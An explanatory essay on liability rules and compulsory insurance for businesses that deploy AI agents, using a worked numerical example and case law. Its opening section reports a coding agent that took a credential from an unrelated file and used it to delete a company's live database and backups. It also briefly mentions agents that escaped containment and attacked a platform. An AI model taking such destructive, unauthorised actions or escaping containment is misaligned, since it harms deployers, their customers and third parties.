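# Compulsory insurance and deployer liability for AI agents

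## What happens when an AI agent causes a loss

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to write and run code, answer customers, change records and make payments. The deployer is the business or person that uses an agent for its own purposes. An agent can cause more harm than its deployer can pay for. One proposed response is a mandate, a legal duty on deployers to hold insurance for what they owe to others. A loss in April 2026 is a fair example of what that insurance would have to deal with.

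### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that provides car-rental businesses with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database those businesses relied on in nine seconds. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence of events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

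The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it encountered a login credential that did not match. It searched for another and found an API token, a string of characters that lets software send commands to an online service, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains at Railway, its hosting company, but the token could also be used to delete stored data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database and the backups PocketOS could see. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation. The newest copy the company still had was three months old.

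When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model composes such an explanation after the event. Crane nonetheless treats it as a confession. One of the listed rules forbade only destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, so it did not cover the agent's order to the hosting company.

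On the Saturday, drivers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By the Monday, Railway had restored the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site.

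The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than the first reports suggested. PocketOS lost a weekend and some of its customers' goodwill, and the rental firms did emergency work by hand while drivers waited. Railway bore the cost of the recovery. Crane had contacted lawyers, but neither his post nor Railway's gives a figure for the loss or mentions compensation. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

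Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He writes that every Railway token has full powers over the account. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make clear which kind to pick. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, which its dashboard already had. PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read and had no recent backup outside Railway. A court dividing the blame would have had four companies to consider.

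*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists similar losses caused by other agents: a Replit coding agent deleted a production database, an agent deleted the emails of a safety researcher at Meta, and OpenAI agents that had escaped containment attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The first two losses fell mainly on the people using the agent, while Hugging Face was a third party.

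*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that insurers separate these two kinds of loss. First-party cover pays for damage to the policyholder's own systems, data or operations. Third-party liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed. The PocketOS deletion caused both kinds of loss, but a mandate of the sort proposed would cover only the claims of the rental firms and the drivers.

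### Where the contracts leave the loss

Five parties matter in most cases of this kind.

| Party | Role | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains and supplies the AI model | Anthropic |
| Application developer | Builds the agent product around the model | Anysphere, maker of Cursor |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work for its own purposes | PocketOS |
| Customer | Buys from the deployer | Car-rental firms |
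| Outsider | Has no contract with the deployer | Drivers who had booked cars |

"Developer" alone refers to either of the first two where the difference between them doesn't matter. Suppliers such as Railway are outside the chain but can contribute to a loss without having built any AI.

Each party has a contract with its neighbour, and the standard contracts shift losses away from the developers. Under Cursor's September 2026 *Terms of Service*, a user who lets the agent run code without manual review takes on all the risk, including data loss. The terms exclude lost profits and other indirect damages, and cap any other damages at the fees the user paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater. A firm paying $500 a month could therefore recover at most $3,000. According to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025), the wording that users bear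 all risks of the AI's suggestions dates from June 2025, ten months before the deletion. Companies can also sign a separate master agreement with Anysphere, and it is not publicly known which contract PocketOS had.

One step up the supply chain, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (November 2026) govern firms that buy access to its models directly. They limit liability to twelve months' fees and exclude lost data and lost profits, even in cases of negligence. The customer must judge whether the models' outputs suit its purpose and where a human should review them. Anthropic promises to defend customers against third-party claims only when those claims concern intellectual property. Railway's terms also cap damages.

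One argument for such caps is that the seller of a cheap, general-purpose tool cannot know which databases each buyer will connect it to. Cursor says in its terms that it would not offer the service without the limits. But if a developer pays only a few thousand dollars when its product destroys something worth millions, it has little financial reason, apart from protecting its reputation and keeping customers, to spend money on preventing the next loss.

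The caps leave most of the loss with the deployer. If the deployer has capped its own liability in its customer contracts, the customer bears the loss instead. Outsiders have signed no contract, so no cap binds them, but they still need to find someone who is legally responsible and able to pay. That cannot be the agent, because, as the actuary James Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, agents are not legal persons anywhere and the law attributes their actions to their owners. In Li's hypothetical example, an agent working for an insurance claims adjuster misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. Proof may also be hard to obtain. Li describes the record of what an agent did as thin and its behaviour as variable from one run to the next.

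### A thousand firms with the same agent

PocketOS got its data back, and its case offers no figures to reason with. The following example is invented, numbers included.

Suppose a thousand small firms each have $200,000 in assets and run the same kind of agent. Each firm faces a 1% chance a year that its agent will cause a client a $2 million loss. The firms can buy a control that holds irreversible actions, such as deletions and payments, until a person approves them. Crane asked for a similar control after the PocketOS deletion, a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. The control costs each firm $8,000 a year, including staff time, and cuts the annual chance of a loss to 0.4%.

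| | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a $2 million loss, per firm | 1% | 0.4% |
| Expected harm per firm per year | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of the control per firm per year | $0 | $8,000 |
| Harm and control together, per firm per year | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Expected number of losses per year, all firms | 10 | 4 |
| Expected harm per year, all firms | $20 million | $8 million |

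Expected harm is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. The control costs $8,000 per firm and reduces expected harm by $12,000, so it is worth buying. Because it cuts the chance of a loss by 0.6 percentage points, it would no longer be worth buying if the typical loss fell below about $1.33 million ($8,000 divided by 0.006).

In the example, a firm that handed over everything it owned would pay a tenth of the client's loss and leave $1.8 million unpaid. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. If no firm had the control or any insurance, clients' unpaid losses would total about $18 million in an average year.

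### Liability, insurance and the reason to take care

Legal liability compensates the victim and gives whoever might have to pay a reason to prevent the harm. Suppose a firm in the example were rich and certain to have to pay for any loss its agent caused. It would buy the control without a regulator requiring it to, because the control costs $8,000 and reduces the firm's expected damages by $12,000. This incentive fails if victims cannot establish who is liable. It also weakens if the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay the damages in full, because a firm cannot lose more than it has.

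A firm that buys liability insurance pays a fixed premium instead of facing an uncertain, possibly ruinous bill. In return, the insurer pays what the firm comes to owe others, up to a limit set in the policy. This works because an insurer can predict the total losses of a thousand firms fairly well, even though it can't predict the losses of any one of them. If the losses in the example are unrelated to one another, the insurer can expect about ten a year, and between four and sixteen in nearly every year. A premium of $20,000 from each firm would cover the claims in an average year, but not the insurer's own costs and profit. However, the losses may be related, because all the firms run the same kind of agent.

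In *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, John Salangsang (2026) argues that cyber insurance is generally written with an intruder in mind, so it may not pay when an agent deletes records using its owner's valid credentials. His example is PocketOS, though he does not mention that Railway restored the data. He adds that a $5 million programme of cover may limit AI claims to $500,000. Insurance brokers were more confident some months earlier. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), they generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far. The two views concern somewhat different policies, and how the wording applies will have to be settled through disputed claims.

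Insurance can also make policyholders careless, because they have less reason to prevent a loss that the insurer will bear. Economists call this moral hazard. If every firm in the example paid the same $20,000 premium whether or not it used the control, a firm that spent $8,000 on the control would get nothing back, and many would leave it out. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for agents, warns of this effect where insurance operates without liability rules tied to specific safeguards.

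Insurers have four main ways to respond, and the first is price. An insurer can charge firms that use the control $8,000 and others $20,000, but only if it knows which firms really have the control switched on. The $12,000 difference is more than the control costs, so firms now save money by adopting it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes pricing of this kind, with higher premiums for more autonomous agents in sensitive work unless the deployer adds safety mechanisms.

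A deductible leaves the first part of any loss with the policyholder. In the example, a $50,000 deductible would give a firm little reason to adopt the control, which would save it 0.6% of $50,000, or $300 a year, against a cost of $8,000. A deductible large enough to make the control worth its cost would be more than these firms own.

The insurer can also make the control a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the firm switches it off. This is a strong threat to the policyholder, but in liability insurance the person who goes unpaid may be the victim. Trout and colleagues recommend earlier checks, in which insurers ask about safeguards before selling a policy and test agents by deliberately trying to make them fail.

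Finally, the insurer can refuse to cover a firm at all. In a voluntary market the firm may carry on uninsured, but under a mandate it could not lawfully run the agent. A mandate would therefore give private insurers some of the power of a licensing authority.

An insurer that has paid for a loss may be able to recover the money through subrogation, which means taking over its policyholder's claim against whoever caused the loss. If a defect in the agent led to the $2 million loss, the insurer would pay the client and then pursue the developer, so the cost would fall on the company best placed to fix the defect. However, the insurer's claim is ordinarily no better than the policyholder's was. If the deployer had agreed to cap the developer's liability at six months' fees, the cap would also bind the insurer, unless a statute gave the insurer its own right to recover.

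*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) drew on the law of nuclear power to recommend that developers of the most advanced models be required to insure against catastrophes they could not afford to cover themselves. Everyday losses like the PocketOS loss call for a different arrangement, because they arise at thousands of small deployers.

The insurer-pays-first scheme, which borrows from the British law on self-driving cars, would require every deployer of an AI agent to hold third-party liability insurance. If an agent harmed someone, the deployer's insurer would compensate the victim directly, before anyone had settled who was at fault. The insurer would then recover the payment from the developer if the developer was responsible.

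## Deciding who must answer to the victim

A liability policy pays only what its holder legally owes. If the drivers who found no booking after the PocketOS deletion have no legal claim against PocketOS, compulsory insurance would pay them nothing, however large the policy. A legislature that wants deployers to insure must therefore first decide who owes what to the victim of an agent's mistake.

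The law can assign liability in four main ways. It can make the deployer liable only for negligence, meaning carelessness. It can make the deployer strictly liable, meaning that the deployer must pay for the harm its agent causes even if it was careful. It can make the developer strictly liable instead. Or it can let the victim claim the whole loss from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

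### What each rule would do to a thousand firms

In the invented example, an $8,000 approval control lowers each firm's yearly chance of causing a $2 million loss from 1% to 0.4%. Suppose for now that every firm can pay what it owes and every valid claim succeeds. The yearly figures per firm would then be as follows.

| Rule | Deployer's expected damages without the control | With the control | Is the control worth $8,000 to the deployer? | Expected harm left with the client if the firm uses the control |
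|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer liable for carelessness | $12,000 | $0 | Yes | $8,000 |
| Deployer strictly liable | $20,000 | $8,000 | Yes | $0 |
| Developer strictly liable | $0 | $0 | No | $0 |
| Both liable for the whole, bill split equally | $10,000 | $4,000 | No | $0 |

Under the carelessness rule, the client has to show that the firm left out a reasonable precaution and that the precaution would have prevented the loss. The control costs less than the harm it prevents, so a court could reasonably find a firm careless for leaving it out. But the control would have stopped only six losses in ten, so a firm without it expects to pay $12,000 in damages rather than $20,000. Clients also need evidence, and the deployer holds most of the relevant permission settings and logs. If fewer than two in three clients with good claims won their cases, the firm's expected damages would fall below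 the control's $8,000 cost, and the control would no longer be worth buying.

Strict liability removes that difficulty, because the client needs to prove only that the firm's agent caused the loss. It gives a solvent firm the same $12,000 incentive to buy the control. The two rules differ in who bears the four losses a year, worth $8 million in total, that would happen even if all thousand firms used the control. Under the carelessness rule, clients bear them because no firm did anything wrong.

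The rules affect how many firms use agents as well as how carefully they use them, a distinction that the economist Steven Shavell worked out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Take a firm that gains $12,000 a year from its agent. Under the carelessness rule, it buys the control for $8,000, owes nothing more and keeps $4,000. Its clients bear $8,000 of expected harm, so the firm and its clients together are $4,000 worse off than if the firm had no agent. A strictly liable firm would have to pay for both the control and the harm, $16,000 in total, so it would not use the agent. Clients who understand the risk can demand a lower price, but outsiders can't. But strict liability also gives clients less reason to keep backups, because they are sure of compensation. Legislatures usually deal with this by reducing the damages of victims who were also careless.

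If the developer alone is liable, the company that can change the product has a reason to make it safer. Suppose a change to the model would cut every firm's risk by a tenth, preventing one $2 million loss a year across the thousand firms without the control. A liable developer would spend up to $2 million a year on that change, whereas no single deployer would gain more than $2,000 a year from it. However, deployers would no longer have a reason to pay for the approval control unless the developer insisted on it. The developer would also raise the price of the agent to recover its costs. If it charged every firm the same extra $20,000, firms that used the agent to draft letters would subsidize firms that let it delete databases, which would discourage safe uses and encourage too many dangerous ones.

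Letting the victim claim the whole sum from either company, which lawyers call joint and several liability, best protects the victim when one company can't pay. A client of a firm with $200,000 in assets could collect the other $1.8 million from the developer. The developer would in effect guarantee its customers' debts, so it would have a reason to choose them carefully. But the deployer's incentive to buy the control depends on how the two companies divide the loss. With an equal split, the control saves the deployer only $6,000, less than it costs. The deployer would have to bear at least two-thirds of each loss for the control to be worth buying. A court could instead divide the loss according to fault, but that would bring back the long technical dispute that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

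### Carelessness in Canada and California

The best-known decision on a deployer's liability is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

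Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had led to a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

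The case was easy to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot, and the airline gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked or why a customer should have trusted the other page more. Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between a service provider and its customer. A driver who had dealt only with a rental firm would find it harder to win a claim against PocketOS, because common-law courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial harm between strangers. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the company that built the chatbot took no part in the case.

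California has written a similar answer into law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, added a section to the state's Civil Code that has been in force since January 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Labour unions supported the bill, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the technology trade group TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

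AB 316 removes one defense without creating a new kind of liability. A plaintiff who relies on California's general negligence rule must still prove a lack of ordinary care. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Under the statute, a deployer in PocketOS's position could still argue that nobody would have expected a coding agent to search an unrelated file for a credential, and that the developer should have prevented it. The developer could still reply that the deployer had left a powerful token within the agent's reach.

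US federal law has no general rule yet on who must answer to the victim. The Trump administration favours lawsuits over new safety rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers agents that act against their operators' wishes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). In the House, Lori Trahan has drafted a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The two proposals would lead to different insurance markets, since only the senators' bill would give deployers a new liability to insure.

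### The European rule on defective products

The European Union has gone further towards strict liability for developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024), treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers access over the internet. The developer counts as the manufacturer, but a deployer that didn't train the model can count as one too if it sells someone else's agent under its own brand, or substantially modifies an agent and then puts it into service.

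An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, but does have to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. That is a harder question for an agent than for an exploding bottle, since an agent that deletes a database may be doing something its user gave it the power to do. The directive contains several aids for the claimant:

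- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or where the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of the AI system.

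The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may restrict this defence. But a deployer's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, and no contract can cap the victim's claim. If a defective model makes the finished agent defective, the model developer and the application developer are each liable for all of the damage.

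The range of harms is much narrower than the range of defendants. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. Property used exclusively for work is excluded, as is any data used professionally. The European Parliament and Council say they excluded professional data to avoid too many lawsuits. Pure economic loss (financial harm without injury or property damage), discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim.

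Almost everything that went wrong at PocketOS would fall outside these limits. The data was commercial, the rental firms are companies, and the drivers lost time and perhaps money. The invented client with a $2 million loss would have no claim under the directive if it were a company, or if the agent had merely sent the client's money to the wrong account. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October 2026 that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. The directive gives such customers no claim for the missing money.

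The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a day earlier than the original text said before it was corrected (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Agents already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. An agent that changes often may not stay under the old directive for long, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one, even if the change came through an update or continuous learning.

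A directive generally binds companies only through national legislation, and many governments are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

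### The directive the Commission withdrew

Victims whose losses fall outside product liability law must rely on contract or on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault claims easier. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the harm (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). It would not have made deployers strictly liable.

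The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to drop the proposal because it foresaw no agreement among governments. It approved the withdrawal in July, and the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made it official that October. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari objected to more regulation. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments' reluctance and pointed to existing laws, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. One of those laws, the AI Act, relies on fines. The Italian member Brando Benifei had argued in an interview published a few days earlier that fines punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation.

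National governments could act without waiting for the EU. They cannot make the directive's product liability rules stricter, but they can still hold companies liable on grounds other than a defect. The directive's preamble mentions strict liability for operators who cause damage with genetically engineered organisms. A country could plausibly impose strict liability on those who operate AI agents too.

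Without such a change, a mandate would mostly insure deployers against claims for carelessness and breach of contract. If the mandate led all thousand firms in the example to buy both the control and the insurance, the firms would be safer, but four losses a year would remain. Unless the clients' contracts provided otherwise, the insurers would owe nothing for those losses, and clients would bear the $8 million of harm.

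### Deployer or developer

The argument for making the deployer answer first is that it chooses the agent's task, decides which accounts and files the agent can reach, and sets when a person must approve an action. The deployer is also the company a victim can most easily identify. A rental firm that lost its bookings knows it bought software from PocketOS, but it may not know which model ran inside which coding tool, or that a hosting company's interface allowed instant deletion.

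However, a deployer cannot inspect or change the model, and may not notice when an update alters its behaviour. It also learns slowly because it sees few losses. At a 1% yearly risk, one of the invented firms would wait a century on average for its first loss, whereas their common developer would see ten a year. Standard terms such as Cursor's largely prevent deployers from passing their losses back up the supply chain, which might otherwise put pressure on the developer. The European Parliament and Council give a related reason for easing the burden of proof in claims against manufacturers, which is that manufacturers have expert knowledge the injured person lacks.

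The most developed alternative to a deployer-first scheme comes from the law of car accidents. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin expect that most crashes will one day result from how cars behave rather than how people drive. They therefore propose "manufacturer enterprise responsibility", under which manufacturers would finance a fund to compensate people for bodily injuries from the operation of highly automated vehicles. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and the fund would largely replace lawsuits over those injuries. The scheme would begin once such vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles.

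Abraham and Rabin's proposal has an advantage over both the European directive and the insurer-pays-first scheme because nobody has to show what was wrong with the software. The directive requires a defect, and an insurer that pays first and then turns to product liability law must eventually establish one too. Under Abraham and Rabin's plan, the manufacturer pays for all the injuries its vehicles cause and decides which improvements are worth making. Nuclear law also concentrates liability on one party, but that party is the plant's operator rather than its builder.

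The idea fits AI agents less well than cars. A passenger in a fully automated car makes few choices that affect safety, while a deployer may give the same agent access to a calendar or to a production database. A crash is also a fairly distinct event, and a fund for bodily injury has a clear scope. An agent's mistakes can include a bad contract, a libel or a missed payment, and a developer responsible for every such loss would have to set prices to cover uses it cannot see. It is also unclear which developer should pay. The company that built the model is often large, but the one that designed the agent's tools and approval steps may be a start-up with little more money than its customers.

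A developer could answer some of these objections by building in an approval step that deployers can't switch off, but it couldn't make the deployer's staff read what they approve. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from the deployer's decisions, which varies by product. In the example, a deployer's control prevents six in ten losses, so the rule should give deployers a reason to use it. For an agent sold with a fixed task and permissions its buyer can't change, Abraham and Rabin's approach would be better.

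## Deciding whether insurance should be compulsory

Liability influences a firm only through the money it could lose. Each of the invented firms has $200,000, a tenth of what its agent could cost a client. The main economic argument for compulsory insurance starts from this gap. To keep the arithmetic simple, the figures below assume strict liability and an insurer that charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

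### What a firm with $200,000 will spend on safety

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard account of how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Such a person takes too little care and is too ready to take up dangerous activities.

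Both effects appear in the example. Without the approval control, an uninsured firm expects to lose $2,000 a year, which is 1% of its assets. With the control, it expects to lose $800. The firm will not buy the control because it costs $8,000 and saves the firm only $1,200. The firm would need about $1.33 million in assets for the purchase to make sense. It will also run an agent that earns it only $3,000 a year, even though the agent causes $20,000 a year in expected harm.

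The problem is milder under a carelessness rule, because a careful firm then avoids liability entirely rather than just lowering its chance of having to pay. If courts made a careless firm pay for every loss, including losses the control would not have stopped, a firm with $800,000 would find the control worth buying, but the firms in this invented example have only $200,000.

These firms also have little reason to insure voluntarily. Shavell points out that if the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go toward liability that person would never have had to pay. For the invented firms, the share is nine-tenths. In his model, owners who dislike risk buy cover only if their assets exceed a certain level, and owners who are indifferent to risk never buy it. The firms with the fewest assets therefore tend to go uninsured when insurance is voluntary.

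### What compulsory cover would change

If the law required every firm to hold $2 million of cover, the result would depend on whether the insurer could tell which firms used the control.

| Per firm, per year | No insurance | Full cover, insurer can see the control | Full cover, insurer cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's expected cost without the control | $2,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Firm's expected cost with the control | $8,800 | $16,000 | $28,000 |
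| Does the firm buy the control? | No | Yes | No |
| Expected harm | $20,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm left with the client | $18,000 | $0 | $0 |

A firm buys a safety control only if doing so lowers its premium. If every firm pays the same premium, insurance still compensates clients for harm, but the agents remain as dangerous as before.

Compulsory cover can even make firms less careful. If a cheaper precaution cut the risk just as much for $1,000 a year, an uninsured firm would buy it to save $1,200. A fully insured firm with a flat premium would not, because its insurer would cover the losses either way. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance altogether, apparently for fear of weakening deterrence. He expects insurers to do better with safety devices they can inspect than with behaviour, such as how well a nuclear operator trains its staff. An approval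 control involves both, since an insurer might confirm that the setting is on without knowing whether anyone reads the requests.

A flat premium still discourages some dangerous uses. A firm whose agent earns $12,000 a year would run it uninsured, but would give it up if it had to buy cover for $20,000. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, makes this argument about the whole AI industry. Premiums based only on a company's size, sector and scale of deployment would not reward precautions, but they would rise as the company did more of the risky activity.

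The safety benefit also depends on the amount of cover. With a $1 million policy, a firm in the example would have about $1.2 million at stake, including its own assets. Even if the insurer priced the control perfectly, the control would save the firm a little over $7,000, too small a saving for the firm to adopt it. A legislature that set a low limit to keep premiums affordable could therefore lose the safety benefit entirely.

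### Insurance or a minimum level of assets

A government could instead let only firms with enough assets run agents. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compared this policy with compulsory insurance. A minimum asset requirement works by excluding the people with the least to lose, who would take the least care. It doesn't make anyone more careful. A requirement of $1.33 million would admit only firms that would buy the control anyway, but it would exclude all thousand invented firms, including any whose agent earned $30,000 a year. Such a firm could pay $16,000 for the control and the remaining harm and still be $14,000 ahead.

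Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe care. A firm with insurance needs only enough money for the premium, which is a small fraction of the possible harm, and the premium gives it a reason to be careful. The best requirement may be for less cover than the full harm, because some people who ought to take part in the activity could not afford full cover. He considers this less of a problem for businesses that can borrow against their expected earnings.

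If insurers cannot observe care, either policy may be better. Shavell gives an example for each case:

- In the first, an activity has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, whatever anyone does. A third of people would gain 15 from it and the rest only 5, so only the first group should take part. An asset requirement of 50 deters the second group, but it also bars people in the first group who own less than 50. Compulsory cover costs 10, which deters the second group and admits anyone in the first who can pay the premium. Insurance wins because precautions make no difference here, so nothing is lost when insurance weakens the reason to take them.
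- In the second, a precaution costing 2.49 cuts the chance of the same harm from 15% to 10%. Someone with 50 to lose gains 2.50 from the precaution and takes it. After paying for compulsory cover, that person has only about 46 left to lose, gains 2.32 from the precaution and stops taking it. An asset requirement wins, because it leaves careful people's incentives alone.

The second danger depends partly on how the legislature drafts the mandate. A firm with $1.5 million in assets would buy the $8,000 control without any insurance, because the control saves it $9,000. If the law required the firm to hold a full $2 million policy at a flat premium, the firm would drop the control. If the law let the firm count its own assets and insure only the missing $500,000, it would still have nearly $1.5 million at stake and would keep the control. Most of the statutes Shavell examined let firms count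 their assets in this way. A rule for agents could do the same, although a victim would then have to collect part of the money from the deployer instead of an insurer.

*Mandatory Residual Tort Liability Insurance and Compensation Reserves* (Seshimo, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance that pays only after the company has used up its own assets. In the model, companies respond by raising money from shareholders until they hold a reserve large enough for the worst liability they expect. If that reserve were $2 million, the owners of a $200,000 business would struggle to find the other $1.8 million. The proposal also conflicts with the aim of paying victims first, because the insurer would owe nothing until the company's assets were exhausted.

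### Where the simple model needs correcting

The figures so far assume that the control takes effort but doesn't reduce the firm's assets. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that the result can change when care costs money. A firm that spends money on safety has less left for its victims if an accident bankrupts it, so the victims in effect bear part of the cost. This subsidy can lead a firm with few assets to take too much care instead of too little, but it is very small when accidents are rare. In the example, the firm spends $8,000 that it would otherwise have lost in bankruptcy in 0.4% of years, so the subsidy is worth $32 a year.

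Another correction matters more for agents. The approval control makes a loss less likely, but many other precautions, such as separate backups or a cap on how much an agent can pay out in a day, make it smaller. Suppose such a precaution would halve each loss in the example, from $2 million to $1 million. It would prevent $10,000 of expected harm a year, but an uninsured firm would gain nothing from it, because a loss of either size would take all of its $200,000. An insurer that could see the precaution would take up to $10,000 off the premium. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) adapts Shavell's model to cases where the injurer controls the size of the harm. It finds that banning judgment-proof people from the activity completely can be best, whereas in Shavell's model the best asset requirement is always lower than the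 possible harm.

Shavell's model also leaves out the owner's wish to stay in business. A bankrupt firm loses its future profits as well as its current assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the prospect of losing those profits can make firms more careful than the judgment-proof theory predicts, and sometimes too careful. In the example, an owner who valued the firm's future at $1.2 million, in addition to its $200,000 in assets, would buy the control without a mandate. The effect reverses if the firm is more likely to fail from poor sales than from an accident, because it then saves its cash and takes even less care than its assets alone would suggest. A start-up running out of money is therefore a worse risk than an established firm with the same bank balance.

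### Evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks

The best evidence on how judgment-proof firms respond to a mandate comes from oil and gas drilling in Texas. In 2001 the state passed a law requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set premiums based on each driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used state records to compare how small and large producers responded. If small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to escape the cost of accidents, they should have changed their behavior the most.

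Boomhower found that under the insurance mandate, small drilling firms' environmental results improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks that production may have cost society more than it was worth. The mandate therefore worked partly by changing which firms did the drilling. A similar rule for AI agents could shift work from small deployers to large ones, which might be safer but would also reduce competition.

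Texas also shows that the public can end up paying despite a mandate. The state's oil regulator, the Railroad Commission, collects financial guarantees called bonds from companies, in amounts that vary with the number of wells each company has. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in the state in one year of the pandemic, leaving many abandoned wells. Virginia Palacios of the campaign group Commission Shift expected taxpayers to pay for plugging them.

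Underground fuel tanks offer a closer test of pricing. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied 14 years of leaks. Michigan had paid for clean-ups through a state fund that did not charge owners according to risk, then closed it and left owners to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White estimated that the change cut leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, because insurers gave owners a financial reason to replace tanks that were likely to leak. Owners were covered before and after the change, so the improvement came from risk-based pricing. Pricing may be harder for AI agents, because an agent's permissions can change in an afternoon, while a tank's age and construction change slowly and are easy to check.

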